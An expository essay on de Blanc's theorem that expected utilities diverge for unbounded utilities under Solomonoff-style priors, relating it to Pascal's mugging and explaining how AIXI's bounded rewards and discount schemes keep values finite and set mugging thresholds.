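# AIXI's bounded, discounted rewards and de Blanc's divergence theorem

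## What did de Blanc prove, and how does it relate to Pascal's mugging?

An expected-utility maximiser gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that this average does not exist for any action the agent has not already tried, if the agent gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express and there is no limit to the size of its utilities. The sum that defines the average does not converge.

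De Blanc's example of a system with such a range of hypotheses was AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. Marcus Hutter (2003) presents it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI acts on an unknown environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as picking the actions with the greatest expected total of discounted reward, weighing up every environment that a program could generate.

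### Sums, programs and priors

An action's expected utility here is the sum, over all hypotheses about the world, of each hypothesis's probability times the utility of the outcome it predicts for that action. This sum always exists for a finite list of hypotheses, but it may not for an infinite one. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … converges to 1, while 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without bound. A series can converge only if its terms shrink towards zero, and de Blanc proves divergence by finding infinitely many terms that don't.

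A function is computable if some program can calculate its value for every input in finite time. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list of results can print them.

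In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used program length to build a prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. A Solomonoff-style prior gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight of roughly 2^−K, where K is the hypothesis's complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. The problem is that some very large numbers have very short descriptions.

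### Yudkowsky's mugger

Eliezer Yudkowsky built a thought experiment on this gap. He named it "Pascal's mugging" on the blog Overcoming Bias in October 2007, as Nick Bostrom notes in *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows make a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high. Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation, and the resulting number, 3↑↑↑↑3, still takes only six characters to write.

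The number therefore adds almost nothing to the complexity of the threat. The rest of the story adds more than one might think, as Yudkowsky granted, because it takes many bits to specify a simulated world with an outside operator and a wizard in it. If it takes a million bits, the prior weight is about 10^−301,030. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that weight still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3, so the expected loss from refusing far outweighs the five dollars.

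One reply is that some other stranger might kill the same number of people if the agent *does* pay, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky thought this reply worked against Pascal's original wager, in which the stakes are infinite and every god has a rival god. With finite stakes, the possibilities cancel only if their tiny probabilities are exactly equal. Otherwise, the difference between the probabilities, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, still determines what the agent does.

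Yudkowsky wrote that he had discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Marcello Herreshoff and Peter de Blanc in the summer of 2006, and that he had no satisfactory resolution. In a paper that appeared in December 2007, de Blanc examined what happens when the agent considers all such possibilities together, whether or not anyone has made a threat.

### From one mugger to an infinite series

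Suppose hypothesis number n has probability c/n², where c is about 0.61 so that the probabilities add up to one, and suppose it predicts an outcome with utility 2^n. The expected utility is the sum of each probability times its utility. Because the utilities rise faster than the probabilities fall, these terms eventually grow without limit, and the sum has no finite value. Without the factor c, the term is about 10 at n = 10, about 2,600 at n = 20, and about 10^26 at n = 100.

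The sum would converge if the probabilities fell like 1/4^n, because the same utilities would then give terms of 1/2^n. So one might hope that a sensible prior makes probabilities fall fast enough.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a draft note, gives an example where a Solomonoff-style prior doesn't shrink fast enough to offset the growth in utility. A program has all of the agent's past observations hard-coded word for word, then computes m↑↑↑m and simulates that many long, happy human lives. Hard-coding the observations takes a huge number of bits, C, which doesn't depend on m. Specifying m adds only about log₂ m bits, so the program's prior weight is about (2^−C)/m. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, each such program contributes about 2^−C × (m↑↑↑m)/m to expected utility. Leaving out the constant factor 2^−C, this is 1 for m = 1, 2 for m = 2, and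 a power tower of 7.6 trillion threes, divided by three, for m = 3.

The terms soon far exceed C, however large it is. More observations don't help either, since the program reproduces whatever the agent has seen. Someone who doesn't think twice as many happy lives are twice as good can reject the example, but de Blanc's theorem doesn't depend on it.

### The theorem of 2007

De Blanc used a simplified setting in which the environment is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent's action is the number it inputs, and the outcome is the number it gets back. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and remembers the results. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with those results, and it assigns each of these functions a positive probability.

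The probabilities must have a computable lower bound, but they need not be computable themselves. A single program must be able to take any hypothesis's number in some standard list of all programs and return a positive fraction no greater than that hypothesis's probability. A Solomonoff-style prior meets this condition because the length of a program gives a minimum weight for the hypothesis it expresses.

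The last assumption concerns the utility function U, which gives each outcome a real number. Its absolute value |U| must never fall below the absolute value of some unbounded computable function, though U need not be computable either. Any unbounded computable utility function qualifies, since it can serve as its own lower bound.

Under these assumptions, the series for the expected utility of any untested input does not converge. Bounded utilities always give a convergent series, so de Blanc concludes that, for computable utility functions, expected utilities converge if and only if the utility function is bounded.

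The proof starts from a function, B, that grows too fast for any program to calculate. If all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and k is an untested action, then B(x) is the largest output that any of the programs from 0 to x gives on input k, ignoring those that never finish. De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The nth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it halts. No program can calculate all of these numbers. If one could, it could also determine whether any given machine ever halts, by running the machine for the number of steps given by the Busy Beaver number for its size and checking whether it had stopped. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine this in general.

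The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the fifth is 47,176,870, after their software had processed about 181 million machines. The sixth is greater than 2↑↑↑5. Its exact value remains unknown, according to *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026).

De Blanc needs the fact that B exceeds every computable function f at infinitely many points. Suppose B exceeded some computable f at only finitely many points. Then adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that lies above B everywhere. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so some program, numbered p, ignores its input and outputs F(p). But program p is one of the programs from 0 to p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the claim that F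 lies above B everywhere.

The next step uses a program n to build a new program that can serve as a hypothesis. On any input the agent has already tried, the new program returns the known result. On any other input, it runs program n on k to obtain a number v, then searches the outcomes 0, 1, 2, … and returns the first one whose utility is guaranteed to have an absolute value of at least v. The search always succeeds because the computable lower bound on |U| is unbounded. When utility equals the outcome, U(y) = y, the new program returns v on any new input. As long as program n halts on k, the new program is a computable function that fits all the data, so the agent must give it a positive probability.

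For each j, f_j is the hypothesis built from the program among 0 to j that achieves the maximum B(j). The utility that f_j predicts for action k has a size of at least B(j).

As for its probability, the construction is mechanical, so a program can work out the number of each new hypothesis from the number of the old program and then look up the floor. Let q(j) be the largest value of 1/floor among the hypotheses built from programs 0 to j, rounded up. (Where the floor comes out at zero or below, the program is not a genuine hypothesis and one can skip it.) Then q is computable, and the probability of f_j is at least 1/q(j). Since B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j, it follows for each of those j that

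p(f_j) × |U(f_j(k))| ≥ (1/q(j)) × B(j) ≥ 1.

B grows without limit, so these j yield infinitely many different hypotheses. The series then has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it cannot converge in any order. The probabilities along this sequence of hypotheses can fall only at a computable rate, and the utilities repeatedly outgrow any such rate.

### No value for any new action

The proof applies to any untested action k, so no untested action has a value. An action the agent has already tried does have one, because every hypothesis that fits the data agrees on its result. But the agent can't compare that value with the value of a new action, since the new action has none.

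De Blanc's agent is in a worse position than Yudkowsky's victim because it cannot rank its actions. A victim who hands over the five dollars ranks paying above not paying, and someone who believes that enormous stakes should override everything else could defend that ranking. De Blanc's agent has its problem even without a mugger. Before anyone mentions them, it gives positive weight to the hypothesis that scratching one's ear will save 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, to the hypothesis that it will save 4↑↑↑↑4, and to the corresponding hypotheses about keeping one's hands still.

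The agent cannot compare two untested actions by subtracting one series from the other, term by term. The hypotheses in the proof would cancel, because each of them predicts the same outcome for every new action, but the proof uses such hypotheses only for convenience. A program can just as easily return the enormous outcome for action k and zero for every other new action, and the same argument then produces infinitely many large terms in the difference.

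### Repeated interaction

The 2007 argument concerns a single question put to a fixed function. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends it to agents that, like AIXI, act and observe repeatedly. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and receives a percept, which may depend on all of its actions so far. The agent evaluates a policy, a rule for choosing each action based on everything that came before. The agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of percepts.

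No program can read an infinite sequence to the end, so de Blanc had to define what it means for such a utility function to be unbounded in a computable way. He requires a program that reads finite beginnings of sequences and, for some of them, returns a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues. If these minimums have no upper limit, the utility function is "computably unbounded from above". For example, suppose the percepts are ones and zeros, and utility is the number of ones before the first zero, or 0 if no zero ever comes. Once the agent has seen 1110, the utility is 3 whatever follows, and a longer run of ones ending in a zero guarantees more.

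The program may run forever on some beginnings, so testing them in order might never finish. De Blanc instead runs the program on more and more beginnings, for more and more steps, until one yields a guarantee of the required size. An environment can then replay that beginning, whatever the agent does, and follow it with filler. The rest of the proof proceeds as in 2007, with a Busy-Beaver-like function setting the size of the guarantees.

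Learning does not solve this problem, because the recorded environments reproduce the agent's whole history exactly. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, a hypothesis that predicted everything so far with certainty never becomes less probable than it was at the start.

This conclusion distinguishes more cases than the 2007 one. If utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or +∞. It is +∞ when the bad outcomes contribute only a finite amount, as they must if utility has a lower limit. If the bad outcomes also contribute an infinite amount, the expected utility is undefined because infinity minus infinity has no value. Likewise, if utility is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or −∞. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions,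 both results apply, so the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

An expected utility of +∞ gives the agent no grounds for preferring one policy to another, because every policy has it, including the policy of doing nothing.

De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption might be that utility depends only on percepts. He compared this to assuming that a person cares about perceiving family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. *Pascal's mugging*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a related warning that people sometimes misread the result as a proof that any agent with unbounded utility over outcomes is inconsistent, which nobody had demonstrated.

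One commenter on the forum objected to the distinction. He argued that an agent knows about outcomes only through its percepts, so one can always convert a utility over outcomes into a utility over percepts by averaging over what the percepts might mean. But that averaging is itself an expected-utility calculation, so his argument seems to assume that such calculations have an answer, which is the point at issue.

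### A counterexample that failed

The 2007 theorem also met a direct challenge on LessWrong. The writer of *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* found the proof hard to follow and tried to refute its conclusion instead. He took a list of hypotheses in which the ith has probability 3/4^i and never predicts an outcome above 2^i, and he set utility equal to the outcome, which is unbounded. Each term is then at most 3/2^i, and the whole sum is at most 3. (The outcomes aren't whole numbers, as the theorem requires, but rounding them down would mend that.)

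The arithmetic is right, but the list of hypotheses is incomplete. The theorem requires it to include every computable function that agrees with the observations. One commenter showed that a function was missing by taking the fourth hypothesis and changing its output on every input the agent had not yet tried. The altered function is computable and fits the data exactly as well as the original, but it is not on the list. The writer conceded the point.

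He also reasonably concluded that the counterexample would work for an agent that could assign zero probability to hypotheses with nothing in their favor except that they haven't been ruled out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except one particular date in October. De Blanc, too, lists using a smaller set of hypotheses as one possible way to avoid the divergence.

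Another commenter proposed keeping all the hypotheses and shrinking each one's probability in proportion to the utility it predicts. The computable floor is an obstacle to this, because setting program n's probability this way requires knowing what program n outputs on action k, and it may never output anything. A third participant thought this made the theorem easy to oversell, since it rests on what he called the "weird constraint" of having to compute a probability for each program without knowing whether the program is a meaningful hypothesis.

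He was right that the theorem depends on its constraint on the prior, since a prior that took account of utilities and had no computable lower bound could escape the theorem. But the constraint is hardly weird for the priors de Blanc had in mind. A Solomonoff-style prior weighs a hypothesis by the length of its program, which anyone can measure without running the program or considering how much utility is at stake.

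## How do bounded rewards and discounting keep AIXI's values finite?

AIXI gives a positive weight to every environment that a program could generate, and those weights have the computable lower bound that de Blanc's theorem requires. Its prior therefore doesn't prevent its expected values from diverging. They stay finite because its utilities are limited. Each reward has a fixed maximum, and AIXI either counts rewards only up to a finite horizon or gives later rewards less and less weight.

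### The value of a policy

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives every step i a weight γ_i, so that a reward r_i at that step counts as γ_i r_i. The weights must be summable, meaning that they have a finite total. Γ_k stands for the weight that remains from step k onwards. In a single environment, the value of a policy at step k is

(1/Γ_k) Σ γ_i r_i, summing over all steps i ≥ k.

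Dividing by Γ_k turns the sum into a weighted average of future rewards. (Where the environment involves chance, r_i is the average reward at step i.) AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages again. Each environment ν has a weight w_ν, which is its prior weight updated on everything observed so far, and the value of the policy is

V = Σ w_ν × (value of the policy in ν), summing over all environments ν.

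If every reward lies between 0 and 1, it takes three lines to show that V does too:

- 0 ≤ γ_i r_i ≤ γ_i at every step.
- 0 ≤ (1/Γ_k) Σ γ_i r_i ≤ 1 in every environment, because the weights γ_i from step k onwards add up to Γ_k.
- 0 ≤ V ≤ 1, because V averages numbers between 0 and 1.

The last line holds for any prior. De Blanc's proof depends on hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, but here a hypothesis with probability p contributes at most p to the sum, and the probabilities add up to 1. The argument also covers rewards between any other two fixed limits, because rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change which policy is best.

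### What happens without one of the conditions

If rewards stay between 0 and 1 but the agent adds them up without discounting and has no end date, a single environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step is enough to make the expected total infinite. The expected total would still be infinite even if every environment eventually stopped giving rewards.

Without discounting, every policy has an expected total reward of +∞, even though each reward is at most 1. An environment can replay the agent's history, run a program that outputs B(n), where B is the function from de Blanc's proof, and then give a reward of 1 for B(n) steps and 0 afterwards. As in that proof, B(n) repeatedly outgrows the rate at which these environments' probabilities fall, so the expected total has infinitely many terms of 1 or more. No reward is negative, so nothing offsets these terms.

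De Blanc's 2009 theorem leads to the same conclusion. Undiscounted total reward is "computably unbounded from above" in his sense, because an agent that has already collected a reward of one million can't finish with less.

Discounting alone doesn't keep the values finite if rewards have no maximum. With weights of 0.95^i, a reward at step 100 is multiplied by about 0.0059, so a reward of 169 counts as about 1, and a reward of 169 × B(n) counts as about B(n). Environments that each give one such reward make the expected value diverge again. A steeper discount doesn't help, because as long as the weight of step 100 is above zero, a program can contain a whole number large enough to offset it.

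The maximum reward could rise over time and the values would still be finite, provided it rose slowly enough. If the reward at step i could be anything up to i, the weights 0.95^i would still keep the discounted total at or below 380. The largest possible discounted total only has to be finite, and a fixed maximum reward with summable weights is the simplest way to ensure that.

### Hutter's assumption came first

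The bound on AIXI's rewards predates de Blanc's theorem. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has a title page dated 17 January 2003 and went online in January 2007. De Blanc's December 2007 paper cites that work.

In that work, Hutter's Assumption 6 requires finite sets of percepts and actions, rewards between 0 and some maximum, and a finite horizon, which is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. He makes this assumption to avoid "cumbersome convergence and existence considerations". Bounded rewards are enough to make the expected values exist. A finite set of percepts is also enough, because each percept includes a reward, and a finite set of rewards has a largest member. The finite set of actions ensures that there is a best action. If there were infinitely many actions and the nth were worth 1 − 1/n, the agent could always find a better one.

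Hutter adds that many of his theorems would survive if he relaxed some or all of these conditions. But de Blanc's work shows that AIXI's prior requires some restriction on the size of rewards, because without one the agent has no usable values to compare. This isn't an objection to AIXI as Hutter defined it, and de Blanc didn't present it as one. His 2009 paper suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

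Hutter does not appear to have answered de Blanc in print. The most likely place for an answer is the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), but none has been found there. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, but their abstract describes a different problem from de Blanc's. Some hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, and it is unclear what utility to assign to a history that breaks off.

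### Immortal agents are lazy

If an agent's lifetime is a finite m steps, its total reward is finite even without discounting, because it can't exceed m times the maximum reward per step. Hutter points out that the lifetime is usually unknown in advance, because how long people keep an agent running depends on how well it performs. One apparent fix is to let m grow without limit and see what the agent does.

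In Hutter's example of what can go wrong, an agent may take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work. A day of work earns 0 and a day of holiday earns 1. If the agent lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off, which earns 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn two thirds of a point per day, or about 73 in total. For a lifetime of m days, the best plan is to work for s days and rest for s², where s + s² = m, which earns m + 1/2 − √(m + 1/4).

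An agent with a longer lifetime should work longer before its first holiday. With a lifetime of 1,001,000 days, it works for 1,000 days first. As the lifetime m goes to infinity, the agent puts off the holiday forever and earns nothing, which Hutter calls "obviously the worst possible behavior". An agent that knew the rules from the start would do the same, so AIXI's uncertainty isn't the cause.

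Any summable discount prevents this. A plan that starts with s days of work is worth at most the weight remaining after day s, which shrinks towards zero as s grows. Endless delay is therefore worth nothing, so an early holiday is better. With weights of 1/(i(i+1)), for example, the first holiday is worth 0.167 after one day of work, 0.190 after two and 0.173 after three, so an agent that cared only about its first holiday would stop working after two days.

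Maximising the average reward per step over an infinite life fails as an alternative to discounting. This average ignores any finite beginning, so an agent could waste its first million steps without lowering it. The average may also not exist. If an agent receives 1 once, 0 twice, 1 four times, 0 eight times and so on, its average keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds.

The other is a window that moves forward with the agent and always covers the same number of steps. Hutter gives a case in which the agent can claim a single reward, worth (k − 1)/k if it claims at step k. Suppose the window covers the present step and the next one. Claiming at the next step is always worth slightly more, so at every step the agent plans to claim at the next one, and it never claims the reward. Fixed weights avoid this inconsistency. A reward at step 500 has the weight γ_500 whether the agent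 considers it at step 1 or step 499, so the passage of time alone gives the agent no reason to change its plan.

### How far ahead each discount looks

How quickly summable weights fall determines how much of the future affects the agent's choices. The effective horizon measures this as how far ahead the agent must look to cover all but a chosen fraction of its remaining weight. Hutter sets that fraction at a half. The examples in the last column are for an agent at step 1,000.

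| Scheme | Weight of step k | Effective horizon at step k | Example at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | about 499,500 if m is a million |
| Geometric | γ^k, with γ below 1 | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 14 if γ = 0.95 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | k | 1,000 |
| Power law | k^(−1−ε), with ε above 0 | about (2^(1/ε) − 1) × k | about 3,000 if ε = 0.5 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k (ln k)²) | about k² | about a million |
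| Universal | 2^(−K(k)) | grows faster than any computable function | unknown |

Geometric discounting is the standard choice, and γ can naturally be read as the probability that the agent survives each step. Hutter has objected to it from the start, writing in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) that it solves the mathematical problem of an infinite future but "is no real solution", because it introduces an effective horizon of its own. In his 2003 text, he calls this an arbitrary time scale, equal to 1/(1 − γ), or 20 steps when γ is 0.95. The theory doesn't determine this number, and any given horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

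A geometric horizon doesn't lengthen as the agent learns more about the world. Whatever the value of γ, an agent choosing between slot machines can settle permanently on an inferior one, because the benefit of trying the others would come too late to count for much. Raising γ towards 1 reduces this problem, but in the limit the agent becomes lazy again.

With power-law discounting, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. Hutter found this appealing because people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. He thought it might serve every practical need, but was still uncomfortable building any such limit into a theory of ideal agents.

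In 2003 Hutter preferred the universal discount, which weights step k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. These weights have a finite sum but don't decrease steadily. A typical fifty-digit number takes about 166 bits to specify, whereas 10^100 has a very short description, so a reward at step 10^100 can count for more than a reward at a typical fifty-digit step.

This also explains the enormous horizon. If f is a computable function, a program for k can be turned into a program for f(k) by adding a fixed number of bits that describe f. The weight of step f(k) is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the weight of step k, however fast f grows. However, K is not computable, so no program can calculate the weights exactly.

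One argument favours shorter horizons. Hutter noted in 2000 that the proofs that AIXI's predictions become accurate cover only horizons much shorter than the agent's age. An agent with a geometric discount eventually meets that condition because its age grows while its horizon stays fixed, but an agent whose horizon grows as fast as its age never does. Hutter thought errors about the remote future might largely cancel out, but he could show this only for environments that divide into independent episodes, such as a series of chess games.

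### Limiting the total instead

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) avoided discounting because they wanted a single measure of intelligence, and a discount would have given a different measure for every value of γ. Discounting keeps the total reward finite and sets how much early rewards matter relative to late ones. Legg and Hutter let the environment determine both by considering only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The value of a policy is then the expected sum of its rewards, which is at most 1.

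An agent whose total reward is capped at 1, with no discounting, has no effective horizon of its own. An environment may give no reward until step 10^100 and then give 1, and that reward counts in full. Another may give half of the remaining reward at each step, which has the same effect as a geometric discount. The cap also shrinks the set of hypotheses, which no longer includes the simple environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step. An agent that has collected 0.9 can be certain that at most 0.1 is left.

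Legg and Hutter considered the objection that nothing requires a universe to limit rewards this way. They replied that a universe doesn't contain rewards for particular agents. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain someone feels on touching a hot object. An accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, and the limit would be a property of that system. They didn't want to put the goal system under the agent's control, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward all the time.

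This reply seems right. It shows that a limit on total reward needn't be a claim about physics, but it doesn't explain why a goal system should have such a limit.

### A choice that remains open

In 2000 and 2003, Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would prove a minor detail, so long as the horizon was large and simple to describe, or a central problem for any system that plans. In a 2006 paper, he showed one respect in which the choice matters less than it might. He compared an agent's average reward over an ever longer life with its discounted future reward at an ever later age. If both converge, they have the same limit, for any sequence of rewards and any summable weights that never increase.

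The average reward and the discounted value may not both converge. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average tends to 1/2, but the value under a geometric discount of 0.95 alternates forever between about 0.513 and 0.487.

The discount also affects what an agent can achieve. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined a strong and a weak sense in which an agent might eventually perform as well as possible in every computable environment. They proved that no agent can do so in the strong sense, and that some agents can in the weak sense, but only under certain discounts.

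*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) keeps both the bounded rewards and the summable weights for an agent that predicts the reward its actions will lead to without building a model of its environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the geometrically discounted sum is multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it in the same range. The paper extends its results to other summable weights only if they shrink at least as fast as some geometric sequence. This condition keeps the effective horizon bounded and rules out quadratic and power-law discounts, under which the ratio between one weight and the next approaches 1.

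In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, list a time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions. For tasks with no fixed end, they write, the trade-off between near and distant rewards "has no unique optimal solution", so whoever specifies the agent has to choose one.

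## Can a bounded agent still be mugged?

Bounded rewards and summable discount weights guarantee that every action has a finite expected value, so an agent can always compare two actions. That removes de Blanc's divergence problem but not necessarily Yudkowsky's Pascal's mugging, because a finite sum can still depend mostly on one very improbable term. Suppose utility is at most 10^100 and ordinary choices are worth about 1. A promise of the maximum that has a 10^−90 probability of being kept then has an expected value of 10^10, and the agent should pursue it over any ordinary choice.

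A bound on reward limits what the mugger can offer. If an unbounded agent doubts the mugger, the mugger can always name a bigger number. With AIXI, the most anyone can promise is the maximum reward at every step from now on, and mentioning 3↑↑↑↑3 of anything adds nothing to that. So there is some probability below which AIXI refuses, however the mugger describes the prize. This threshold depends on the agent's design.

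### The price of a promise

Suppose an agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it expects an average of 0.5 per step. A mugger asks it to give up a reward of 1 now. In return, with probability p, it will receive 1 at every later step. If the mugger is lying, the agent goes back to an average of 0.5 per step.

With a geometric discount of γ = 0.99, all later steps together weigh 99 times as much as the present one. If true, the promise would add 0.5 to the reward at each later step, so it would be worth 49.5. The agent pays if 49.5p is more than 1, so p must be above about 2%. With γ = 1 − 10^−9, the promise would be worth about 500 million, and the agent pays if p is above about 2 × 10^−9.

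The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let c be the reward the agent gives up at step k, and let b be the reward it otherwise expects per step. Paying costs c × γ_k. A true promise adds 1 − b to every later reward, which is worth (1 − b) × Γ_{k+1}, where Γ_{k+1} is the total weight of the steps after k. So the agent pays when

p > (c / (1 − b)) × (γ_k / Γ_{k+1}).

The table applies this to several discounts, with c = 1 and b = 0.5.

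| Weight of step k | Threshold for p | At step 1,000 | At step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^k | 2(1 − γ)/γ | 2 × 10^−2 | 2 × 10^−2 |
| (1 − 10^−9)^k | 2(1 − γ)/γ | 2 × 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 1/k² | about 2/k | 2 × 10^−3 | 2 × 10^−6 |
| 1/(k (ln k)²) | about 2/(k ln k) | 3 × 10^−4 | 1.4 × 10^−7 |
| 1 up to step 1,000,000, then 0 | 2/(1,000,000 − k) | 2 × 10^−6 | never pays |

An agent with a geometric discount has the same threshold throughout its life. With weights of 1/k², the agent gets easier to mug as it ages because its horizon keeps lengthening. An agent with a fixed lifetime gets harder to mug, and it can't be mugged on its last step because there is no later reward to promise. Under the universal discount, whose weights don't decrease steadily, the threshold rises and falls irregularly, and the agent loses much more by giving up a reward at step 10^100 than at a typical step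 nearby.

So by choosing the discount, the designer decides how unlikely a mugger's claim can be before the agent ignores it. Hutter called the choice of horizon "the only significant arbitrariness" in AIXI, and nothing else in the theory determines whether the agent should act on a chance of one in fifty or one in 500 million.

The range of rewards matters too. If ordinary rewards stay around 0.5 but the maximum is a million instead of 1, the threshold at γ = 0.99 drops from 2% to about one in a hundred million. People online have disagreed over whether a bound solves the puzzle, since a finite payoff of 10^100 lives seems to work just as well as an unlimited one. Both sides are partly right, because a bound protects the agent only if ordinary stakes are a reasonable fraction of the largest possible ones.

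*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) deliberately widens the range of rewards that its agent considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as some large negative number, −L. Whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to trigger this, even if the agent otherwise expects perfect rewards. The small probability of a vast loss is meant to control the decision, because it keeps the agent away from untried schemes.

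### An agent with almost everything

A thought experiment from the online discussion targets bounded utility. It uses a scale on which a billion years of happy life are worth 80 points, a googol (10^100) years are worth 99, and 4↑↑↑↑4 years are worth just under 100. On this scale, Yudkowsky's original mugger has little to offer. But suppose the agent has already lived through 4↑↑↑↑4 happy years. A stranger tells it that those years were an illusion and that it is really a billion years old and living in a simulation. For five dollars, he will extend its life to a googol years.

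The agent stands to gain 19 points if the mugger is telling the truth. If he is lying, the agent is already within, say, a millionth of a point of the maximum of 100, so five dollars can hardly matter. It should therefore pay if the probability that he is honest is above about one in 19 million, and this threshold keeps falling as the agent gets closer to the maximum. The agent acts on the mugger's unlikely story because that is the one case in which its choices still make a difference.

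One suggested repair was to count only future events, so that the agent always has 100 points available. A critic answered that this leads to procrastination. If the next fifty healthy years are worth 90 points, only 10 are left for everything after them, and the agent would accept ten days in bed fifty years from now in exchange for one free day this year. When the fifty years end, the scale resets and the agent makes the same trade again.

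Another participant preferred to spread the points over many scales, from a normal human lifespan up to an infinite one, with some points for relative achievements, such as living for a good share of the years that the actual laws of physics allow. Such an agent nearly always has something realistic left to gain. But the thought experiment's inventor noted that once it had secured 3↑↑↑3 years, it would spend almost all its resources looking for a way out of its universe and only a minuscule fraction on enjoying itself. He was inclined to accept this, because a minuscule fraction of 3↑↑↑3 years is still an enormous amount of fun.

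Someone else proposed testing the mugger by asking him for a five-dollar loan, repayable over nearly 4↑↑↑↑4 years, which an honest mugger should gladly grant. That might expose a particular liar, but the inventor replied that an agent that consistently maximises expected utility can come up with harebrained schemes without a mugger.

 The example works against utilities that depend on what has really happened, but it does not carry over to AIXI. AIXI's rewards are part of what it perceives, so a stranger can't cancel past rewards by calling them an illusion. An AIXI that expects 0.99 per step, with γ = 0.99, would refuse to give up a reward of 1 even for a certain promise, because the promise could add only 0.99 in total. (Threats are another matter, since such an agent has a lot to lose.)

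### How probable is the mugger's story?

The thresholds matter only relative to the p that a Solomonoff-style prior would assign. The estimate below is informal, based on program lengths, and does not come from the literature.

We can take the shortest program for an ordinary world that fits everything the agent has seen and add an instruction: if the agent pays at this moment, give it a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The longer program fits the history equally well because the added instruction hasn't taken effect yet. If the addition takes d bits, the new program has 2^−d times the weight of the old one. Most of those bits specify the moment and the action. "Reward 1 forever" takes only a few bits, so the size of the prize adds very little to d.

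The thresholds can also be expressed in bits. A threshold of 2% is about 2^−5.6, so the agent with γ = 0.99 refuses any story that adds six bits or more, which surely includes every mugger's story. With γ = 1 − 10^−9, the story has to add at least 29 bits, roughly four characters of text, for the agent to refuse. With γ = 1 − 10^−100, it has to add 332 bits, and a short sentence might not be enough.

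Ebtekar and Cohen define the stopping complexity of a moment as the length of the shortest program that reads through the history and halts exactly there. The first offer from someone claiming powers from outside the universe has a low stopping complexity, because "halt at the first such offer" is a short instruction. A typical later offer takes more bits, since the program also has to count offers. A mugger therefore has the best chance of success with an agent that has never met a mugger before.

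Other programs reward the agent for refusing. They are about as long, since they only swap one action for the other, so they cancel part of the expected gain from paying. The mugger's words may still make the prize more likely after paying than after refusing, if worlds in which people's claims are true tend to have shorter descriptions. In Yudkowsky's version, multiplying any such difference by 3↑↑↑↑3 makes it decisive. When rewards are bounded, the difference itself has to exceed the threshold. If the prize has a probability of 10^−6 after paying and 0.9 × 10^−6 after refusing, the difference is worth about 0.000005 to the agent with γ = 0.99, which gives up 1 by paying.

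### Can the agent learn better?

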